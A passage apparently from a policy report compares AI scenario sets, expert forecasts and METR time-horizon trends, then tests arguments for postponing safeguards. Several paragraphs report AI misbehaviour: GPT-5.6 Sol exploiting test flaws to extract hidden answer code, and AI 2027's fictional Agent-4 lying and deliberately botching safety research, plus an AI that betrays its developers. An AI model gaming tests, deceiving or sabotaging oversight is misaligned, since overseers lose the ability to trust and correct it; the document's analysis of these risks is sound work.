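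In the faster scenarios, safeguards improve for different reasons or do not improve. "Augmented Growth" has the best security score, but its progress on safety comes after dangerous incidents frighten governments into cooperating. Anyone who plans around those safeguards must therefore assume that the incidents happen too. In "Transformation Economy", technical research makes most AI behave as its operators intend, though open-weight models still give attackers considerable help. In "Take-Off", the leading system hides its goals, each fix appears to work, and people under pressure to win the race dismiss the warnings.

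In an annex on the evidence, the Government Office for Science also says that security measures typically lag behind capability, and that human-level AI in high-risk fields such as cyber offence will probably arrive before anyone has a robust way to align it. According to "Slow Burn", if progress slows, sudden breakthroughs later may be more likely to surprise institutions, because developers will keep looking for new designs that get around the obstacles. Organisations may have more time to prepare for such a breakthrough, or it may catch them off guard.

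The guidance to departments includes an exercise that would expose some of these assumptions. Users take a policy they expect to work and ask what happens if it fails. In the guidance's example, the government and leading AI companies have agreed on checks, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations built its set, Advanced AI Possible Futures, between August 2024 and April 2025. The team began with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed to influence one another least. Each became a yes-or-no parameter with a fairly precise definition. For example, automated AI R&D counts as achieved if AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster.

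Three of the nine are safeguards:

- *Guardrails against misuse*: protections in closed models and biological design tools that are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- *Scalable alignment*: a known method that makes AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work accurately.
- *Multilateral AI safety agreement*: a binding framework that includes the United States, the EU and China, has at least 20 members, and restricts the development of AI above a certain threshold.

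The team could therefore include one future with a treaty and another without, which makes this set less suitable than the British one for testing what a new treaty would add. The definitions also need care, because misuse counts as large-scale only if it causes more than a million deaths or 100 billion in economic damage, or shifts an election result by more than 3%. An attack that caused half that damage would be compatible with "sufficient" guardrails.

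The Centre left protection against the theft of model weights out of its final nine parameters. It treated such protection as an upstream cause that matters mainly because theft could put powerful models into public hands or help China catch up. An official considering a security rule for model weights would have to trace the rule's effects through those other parameters.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded some by looking at pairs and triplets, and it published four exclusions. The written codings, in which 1 means yes and 0 means no, do not always match the reasons or definitions:

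| Reason for the exclusion | Written coding | Check against the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment matters less if AI has not automated AI research | alignment 0, automated R&D 0 | Keeps only those slower futures in which alignment is solved |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead conflict unless there is an international agreement | front-runner 1, narrow lead 1, agreement 0 | Works if "narrow" means under a year, as in the parameter list; the explanation says at least a year |
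| Open-weight models without large-scale misuse are less relevant to policy | open-weight models 1, guardrails 0 | Guardrails should be 1, since 0 means that they fail |
| An arms race is unrealistic without automated AI research | rivalry 1, automated R&D 0 | Matches |

The mistake over guardrails is the most serious. Read literally, the third coding excludes the futures in which open-weight models spread and guardrails fail, which are the ones the Centre wanted to keep. The definition doesn't quite suit the purpose either, because it covers guardrails in closed models but not protections in open ones. The first exclusion is also odd, because the only slower futures it leaves are those in which alignment is solved. If alignment matters less in slower futures, the team could have ignored that parameter there. The team probably worked from its verbal descriptions, so these errors may not have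 affected the stories, but they make the codings an unreliable basis for reconstructing the set.

The four exclusions leave fewer than half of the combinations. They don't touch the parameter for economically useful agents, which can take both values. Front-runner, narrow lead and agreement keep seven of their eight combinations, and open-weight models and guardrails keep three of four. Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry keep five of eight. The number left is

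2 × 7 × 3 × 5 = 210

Without the exclusion about open-weight models, there would be 280 combinations. The Centre says it dropped this group to keep the set relevant to policy and manageable, not because such futures were unlikely. As a result, powerful open-weight models always come with large-scale misuse in the combinations the Centre meant to keep. This pattern comes from an editorial decision, so it is not evidence that misuse is almost certain.

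Reducing the 210 combinations to about ten archetypes took much more judgement than the exclusions did. The team grouped similar futures, decided which groups were "must-have" and aimed for no more than ten. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry then commented on the drafts. The team had at first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. After some reviewers argued that rival powers might act more cautiously, it wrote one ending for each view.

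The Centre eventually published five scenarios with two endings each:

- The Plateau ends in "A Bright Winter" or "Decentralised Mayhem".
- Big AI ends in "The Agent Economy" or "Silicon Blackmail".
- Diplomacy ends in "Licensed Utopia" or "Unstable Pause".
- Arms Race ends in "Hot War" or "Multipolar World".
- Take-off ends in "The Cognitive Revolution" or "Loss of Control".

The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. It did attach numbers to them, such as the computing power used in the largest training run, which initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. In every scenario, this growth slows over time. The Centre chose these rates to match the narratives, so the rates are not independent evidence for the scenarios.

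### Four rates of progress

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, asked the narrower question of how capable AI might be by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on published research, expert interviews and foresight exercises, and extends past trends to make the results more concrete. It describes AI using the OECD's trial capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation.

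The resulting scenarios fall into four classes. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was in late 2025 and needs a lot of human help to do tasks that take people hours. If progress slows, AI can do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. If progress continues, it can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of thinking. Each class has two variants. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but AI remains poor at learning and remembering.

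The OECD team judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios and did not assign them probabilities. Its experts had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress.

An annex gives the task lengths behind the extrapolations, which are time horizons at a 50% success rate:

| Field | Task length in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months |
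| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months |

Each class has its own rule for extending these trends. In software engineering, the 2025 task length at an 80% success rate was 26 minutes. Counting 59 months from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the rules give roughly these results for mid-2030:

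| Class | Rule | Software task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | stops at double the 2025 length | 52 minutes |
| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 12 hours |
| Continues | each doubling takes 7 months | 150 hours, about a working month |
| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | decades of work |

For the slowing class, *n* doublings take 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months, so there is time for only 4.8 doublings, compared with more than 17 for the accelerating class. The accelerating class uses the same kind of curve as one version of the AI 2027 timelines model and is just as sensitive to the chosen percentage. Hobbs and colleagues use 10%, which they call "relatively arbitrary". Their accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

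Later measurements exceeded the stalling class's cap almost immediately. The cap is double the 2025 length, which at a 50% success rate is 274 minutes, or about 4.6 hours. (The annex's text gives GPT-5's length as 217 minutes, but its table gives 137. The 217 is probably a slip, since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes.) The Government Office for Science cites METR's figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 5 hours, is above the cap.

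The measured 12 hours was above all four curves. A steady seven-month doubling would have reached about 4 hours by February 2026 and 12 around the start of 2027. The accelerating curve is barely higher in its first six months. METR revised its set of tasks between the two measurements, so they aren't strictly comparable, and they cover only one of the seven fields. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but the stalling class now needs a higher ceiling for software.

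The British publication has a related difficulty, because it sorts its scenarios by whether current trends slow, continue or take off, but gives two different rates for the trend. In its introduction, the time horizon rises from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. Its evidence annex gives a doubling time of seven months. Over four years, the first rate would produce about 16 doublings and the second about seven.

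The OECD's classes are less informative about safeguards than the other two sets because they describe what AI can do, not how well people are protected from it. In the slowing class, AI typically relies on people to review important decisions because the technology is limited. No law or company policy in the scenario requires the review. If AI improves faster than that, it needs less human help, and the protection that help happened to provide shrinks.

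### Why counting scenarios says nothing about likelihood

Three of the five British scenarios in the 2026 set have a security score of 4 or 5, but this does not mean that defences have a 60% chance of holding up. The Government Office for Science chose the scenarios to differ from one another and to challenge policymakers. If it had split "Take-Off" in two to explore two kinds of rogue AI, the share would have dropped to 50% without any change in the world. The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, so even if each had a probability, the five would not have to add up to 100%.

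The number of slow futures in these scenario sets is little evidence of how likely a slowdown is, because it changed without anyone making a forecast. One of the five British scenarios had the lowest capability score in 2023, and two of the five did in 2026. Evidence about AI progress hardly explains the increase, since AI advanced dramatically in between. The team had lowered the capability score of the old "Wild West" scenario from 3 to 1 when it became "Open Frontier", so that it would represent a slowdown. The Department of Health and Social Care left out both slow scenarios when it adapted the set, because it wanted to study how the health system would cope with advanced AI.

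Counting the full list of combinations is no better. Suppose that each of five uncertainties has a 90% chance of going one way, independently of the others (the figures are invented). The most likely of the 32 combinations then has a probability of

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%, while the least likely has 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. They each occupy one row in the table. The same goes for the 210 combinations left by the Centre's exclusions, most of which may be very improbable.

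A future's absence from a set is equally weak evidence that it is unlikely. The British team of 2023 left out benign futures on purpose, and the Centre left out futures in which open-weight models are not misused. Both choices make safeguards look more necessary than a representative sample of futures might. Applied literally, the Centre's first coding would make alignment look less necessary in slower futures.

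Finding the same future in several sets should add little to a reader's confidence, because the sets' producers have influenced one another. Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised on the British update, and he and Docherty both contributed to the Centre's scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 also contributed, and the Centre used their estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Consulting the same few specialists makes sense in a small field, but it means the three sets are not independent.

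Planners can find a plan's weaknesses without any probabilities, but to decide how much to spend on fixing them they need a forecast.

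## Surveys, forecasting panels and trend models, and why their dates differ

Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive mainly by asking people for probabilities, or by measuring AI systems over several years and extending the trend. The best-known results range from the late 2020s to around 2050. Much of that spread arises because the forecasts are for different milestones, but some of it is real disagreement that better definitions would not remove.

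### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published in the leading AI journals and conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 of them to questions nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge when this would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*). The forecast therefore excludes a war that halted research and, arguably, a government ban.

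Each respondent supplies a few points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averages the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's 50% year, although two of the three think arrival by then is less likely than not.

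In the 2023 survey, the combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% year was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In the next survey, which collected answers in December 2024, the 50% year was 2042.

The wording of a question can change forecast dates more than several years of AI progress do. The same 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, when it asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. These dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and responded to the phrasing. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, attribute the later date partly to the time that economic deployment takes. That doesn't explain the gap, because AI Impacts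 asked when occupations could be automated, regardless of when they would be.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel that answers new questions every month. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the American public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

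The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. It didn't ask directly when such a system would exist, so an expert who expects the technology in 2045, but also expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2050.

The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens at all. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. Because the years are conditional, 2050 is not the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. If the medians were one person's answers, the overall chance by 2050 would be

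0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities on questions with written rules for settling them and revise their answers at any time. The site combines these answers into a community forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

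The Metaculus question on AGI must be possible to settle, so its rules describe a narrower target than most people's idea of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this makes its forecast date earlier than those from surveys. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes robotics, where AI lags, and too loose because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insights. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

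### Extending the time horizon to a working month

METR's time horizons allow anyone to calculate a date without asking for opinions. A common target is a task that takes a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

*D* × log₂(167 / *h*)

The two starting points below are METR's 12-hour figure at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6 and its 3.1-hour figure at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. The dates count from the month METR added each model to its chart, although the 12-hour figure includes a correction METR made in March.

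| Starting point | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 5.75 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

METR's long-run doubling time for the period since 2019 is seven months, and the recent pace is close to four months. Using seven months instead of four makes the date 12 months later in the first row and 17 months later in the second. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds roughly another year.

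If the true time horizon is half the measured one, the forecast slips by only one doubling, which is four or seven months depending on the doubling time used. The shape of the curve can matter far more than this error in the starting point. METR points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, a single parameter for how quickly the doublings speed up can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for setting it.

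A month-long horizon also wouldn't mean that an AI system could replace an employee for a month. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects require people to work with others. The horizon varies by field. For tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That is a lag of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons in both fields double equally fast, computer use would reach a horizon of one working month between 21 months and almost four years after software does.

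### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people 8 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

To estimate a system's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. For example, under METR's formula with β set to 1, a hypothetical system with a true horizon of 60 hours would succeed on 75% of 20-hour tasks, and one with a true horizon of 120 hours would succeed on 86%. On a set of ten such tasks, the two systems would differ by about one success, although one horizon is twice the other.

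The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) calculates in a March note that where researchers have estimated a task's length instead of timing people, only 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

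Very short tasks can distort the estimate of a long time horizon. When the note's author changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The estimate fell because the model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its midpoint outwards. The author separately left out the tasks that METR has made public, which lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes would delay the projected date of a working-month horizon by only three to five months, so the projection is less sensitive to the choice of tasks than the estimate is.

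Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model on a limited budget and an assessment of conceptual arguments.

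In November METR published a revised plot with much longer tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For instance, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction.

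### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AGI can't be checked yet, but some forecasts of nearer events can. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems reached that level in July 2025. If forecasts of 2.3% are accurate, such events should happen about once in every 43 forecasts, so one surprise proves little. But the institute's panel soon also underestimated AI progress.

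In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

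The panel's answers were also hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months means a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027. Yet when the institute asked when the horizon would reach 8 hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Probably few of them checked one answer against the other, though they may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026.

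The dates have also kept moving earlier, which is another sign of past error. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. The Metaculus median moved about 37 years earlier in about six years, and AI Impacts' 50% year moved 18 years earlier between the surveys of 2022 and 2024. Earlier forecasters apparently gave too little weight to fast progress, although a single shock, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, may account for much of the change. AI 2027 erred in the other direction by expecting coding agents to improve faster in 2025 than they did, and its authors moved their dates later before moving them earlier again.

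Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts. The same literature describes a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast is made. The latest AI Impacts survey put its milestone about 17 years ahead, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put theirs 24 years ahead, so both fit the pattern. This is a reason to doubt that the exact years are very informative, though it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

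### RAND's assessment of the methods

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is a useful guide to these methods, but it needs to be read with some care. RAND staff found invented citations, outdated facts and conflated concepts while revising the language models' drafts, and each co-author then checked every reference. At least one confusion remains, over "high-level machine intelligence", the milestone in the AI Impacts survey. The review's summary defines it as machines that outperform people at every task, but a later chapter applies the same survey's results to a much lower bar, carrying out most professions as well as a typical person.

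The review's description of AI capabilities is also out of date. It dates from early 2026 and cites a time horizon of nearly five hours, but METR has since measured more than twice that for Opus 4.6. The review's conclusions about method depend less on such figures.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that people call the arrival of AGI. First, a system with the relevant ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Second, organisations build it into products and everyday work. Third, it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The gaps between these events were long in past technological revolutions. For example, American factories took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity. Software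 spreads faster, so the gaps may be shorter for AI.

Their second complaint is a lack of validation. Single teams or individuals build most of the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines model shows what such checking can achieve, but it came from a volunteer after the model was famous. In climate science and economics, competing research groups do this work.

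The third issue is independence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's score. METR is more independent, but not entirely free of company influence. METR discloses that it tested Opus 5.5 without payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed it off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

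Sarma and colleagues rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal, along with growth in computing power and investment, but rate predictions of a specific year as weak. They argue that the general movement can be trusted because surveys, forecasting sites and models are independent methods that moved together. The methods seem less independent than this implies. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about METR's chart, the AI Futures Project builds its model on METR's data, and Metaculus users can read all of them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Forecasts can also affect what they predict, for instance when an early date attracts investment that speeds up development.

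### The producers compared

The table covers the main producers of forecasts and scenarios, including those that publish stories or sets of contrasting futures.

| Producer | What it dates or describes | Probabilities | Treatment of policy | Main funding | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | When machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | Assumes no major disruption to science | Grants and donations | Surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
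| Forecasting Research Institute | When most of its panel will agree that AGI exists | Yes | Left to each forecaster | Philanthropic grants | Monthly surveys on changing topics |
| Metaculus | When an AI system will meet a written test for AGI | Yes | Left to each forecaster | Grants and paid forecasting work | Continuous |
| METR | Length of the software tasks AI can complete | Error ranges | Not modelled | Donations | As it tests new models |
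| AI Futures Project | When AI will take over coding and AI research, plus a detailed story | For the dates, not for the endings | Dates assume developers go as fast as they can | Donations and grants | Several times a year |
| Government Office for Science | Five futures for 2030 | No | Leaves out new UK government action | British government | 2023 and 2026 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five futures with two endings each | No | A safety treaty is one of the variables | Philanthropic donations | One edition, 2025 |
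| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Four rates of progress to 2030 | No | Mostly left out | Member governments | One edition, 2026 |

The METR extrapolations and the panel's date of 2050 differ largely because they forecast different things. An AI system that completes month-long software tasks half the time is much less capable than one that beats most professionals in every desk job, and the first could arrive by 2028 without contradicting the panel's answer. The forecasts also differ in their conditions. The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody slowing development down, whereas Metaculus users and the panel can allow for regulation, war or a collapse in investment. Some forecasts are also older than others, and a survey from 2023 cannot reflect what AI systems have done since.

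However, definitions do not explain why the AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute dates differ. The AI Impacts milestone is harder because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute's covers only desk work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people. The harder milestone should come later, yet AI Impacts' respondents put it at 2042 and the institute's experts put theirs at 2050. The institute's milestone does require a product on the market and the agreement of a majority, which might add a few years. The rest of the gap must come from who answered and how they read the question, or from disagreement about AI itself.

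Some disagreement remains even when forecasters answer the same question. AI 2027 used one definition of a superhuman coder, but its forecasters still gave medians up to five years apart. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 at 81% or more. Another quarter put it at 30% or less.

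Forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about whether success on tidy, checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that it mostly doesn't. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show systems handling much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the extrapolated dates are correct at most for benchmarks, and useful automation of research will arrive later.

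Forecasters also disagree about how much AI is already speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, they would double every two months instead of every four, and the 3.8 doublings in the first extrapolation would take less than eight months. But Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

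The two findings can both be true. Anthropic may be gaining more from AI than OpenAI or Google, or its models may be improving quickly on benchmarks without improving as much at messy work. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and such data would help settle the question. A third dispute, over whether today's methods can reach general intelligence at all, will probably take longer to settle, because the sceptics expect benchmark scores to keep rising even if they are right.

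Even so, forecasters with different medians often disagree less than those medians suggest. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The essay's own forecast, for AI that transforms the world, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Each forecast therefore gives substantial weight to the years around the other's median.

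## Can an expected later development justify waiting? The argument premise by premise

With forecasts as broad as these, Forethought argues that most people shouldn't be trying to pick a winner between short and long timelines. But an official with an expensive rule to approve or postpone still has to do one or the other. A scenario in which the problem gets easier can seem to settle the matter, through an argument with five premises:

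1. A scenario describes some development by a certain date.
2. That is a reason to expect the development by then.
3. The development would make the safeguard cheaper, better or unnecessary.
4. Serious harm will not come first.
5. Waiting does not make the development less likely or later.

The conclusion is that the safeguard can wait. Anyone can check the first premise by reading the scenario. The other premises are claims about the world, and citing the scenario does little to support them. The argument works only if all the premises are true, so small doubts about each add up, as they do for the steps of a detailed story.

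### Better defences and the security rule

The British official who wants to postpone a rule on protecting model weights cites "Slow Burn", a scenario in which defences keep pace with attackers. The scenario's passage on security doesn't mention the theft of model weights, so the official has already assumed that defences which hold up in general will also hold up against people trying to steal weights.

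The official could defend the step from scenario to expectation by pointing out that experts reviewed the scenario and that it includes a mechanism, AI that helps people find and repair security flaws. That makes the possibility worth taking seriously. But attackers can use the same models to search for flaws, and in "Open Frontier" the attackers generally stay ahead. Since the Government Office for Science gave neither scenario a probability, the official could ask forecasters how likely adequate defences are by 2030 across all futures. Their forecast would be a proper basis for expecting such defences, and the case for waiting would then rest on it instead of the scenario.

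Even if the forecasters are encouraging, it matters whether better defences would make the rule cheaper to follow or make it unnecessary. If they only make it cheaper, companies will still have to comply eventually, and the delay saves the difference in cost. The rule becomes unnecessary only if weights are safe without it, and software with fewer flaws does not stop a bribed employee from copying the weights. The official might therefore postpone the expensive rebuilding of software, which AI may soon do better, and require the rest now. Some of the rest may burden companies little. In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes one of its models much harder to steal by closing high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres, which the AI Futures Project estimates would slow research relatively little.

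OpenBrain closes those connections after China has already stolen the previous model, and it cannot get that model back. An official who waits assumes that nothing similar will happen in the meantime. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows only after 2028, so progress before then could be as fast as it has been recently. The official can fairly reply that, when progress is fast, stolen models lose their value as better ones appear. But when progress slows, as it does in "Slow Burn", a model stolen in 2028 stays close to the frontier for longer, so an early theft does more damage in the scenario the official cites.

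The official's strongest premise is the last one, that waiting does not hold the defences back. "Slow Burn" leaves out new action by the UK government, so in that scenario the defences improve without the rule. Software vendors also have commercial reasons to repair flaws whether or not Britain regulates AI companies. But protection for model weights is a more specialised product that few companies need. If no government requires it, they may buy less of it and suppliers may develop it more slowly. Overall, the argument could justify postponing only the parts of the rule that general progress in software security would replace, and only if a forecast supports that progress and the interim risk is tolerable.

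### Safety research and the slowdown ending

Someone might cite the slowdown ending of AI 2027 to argue that most safety research can wait, because in that ending AI systems do the bulk of it in about half a year. Even the scenario's authors call the technical assumptions optimistic, but the speed is attractive. Safer-1, the first system that OpenBrain builds after slowing down, multiplies the pace of AI research by 20. If safety research speeds up just as much, a year of today's work would take

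52 / 20 = 2.6 weeks

and paying people to do it now looks wasteful. But when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down, it leads its Chinese rival by only two months, or just under nine weeks. Those 2.6 weeks would use up about 30% of the lead. Research finished earlier would save the company time when it has the least to spare.

The half-year of progress also depends on people who had already learned the field. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain brings in outside experts at once, and hundreds more researchers join around the end of the year. The team catches Agent-4 lying about its discoveries because its members are experts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and know which follow-up questions to ask. The best-resourced research programme makes AI reason in plain English, as systems did in 2025. If funders had put off safety research until 2027,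 OpenBrain would have had fewer experts to recruit and fewer ideas to try, so waiting would have made the rescue less likely.

A defender of waiting could answer that other AI researchers can retrain quickly and that much of today's safety research will not apply to later systems. Both may be true. But in the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work, before the slowdown, on the small part of safety research that might solve the problem or expose it. Leaving the research to the most capable AI would therefore mean leaving it to the system under investigation.

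The Chinese company in the slowdown ending does rely on a late solution. It suspects that its own AI is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. Its leaders choose a safety strategy that seems promising to everyone in the room, but the AI later betrays them and they lose control of it. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real companies, but this outcome weakens the ending as a reason to wait.

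### AI systems as safety researchers

The claim that AI systems will do the safety research now rests on experiments as well as fiction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which two of them carried out at Anthropic. It examined whether agents could correct ten known failures in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

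For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and proposed a training method. It then trained a small open-weight model on a single chip for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring AI checked their code before each run. Any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions was disqualified.

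The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to punish lopsided results. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and 5% on a fourth has an ordinary average of 61%, but its geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/4) = 0.4

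or 40%. If it makes no progress on the fourth benchmark, the score drops to zero.

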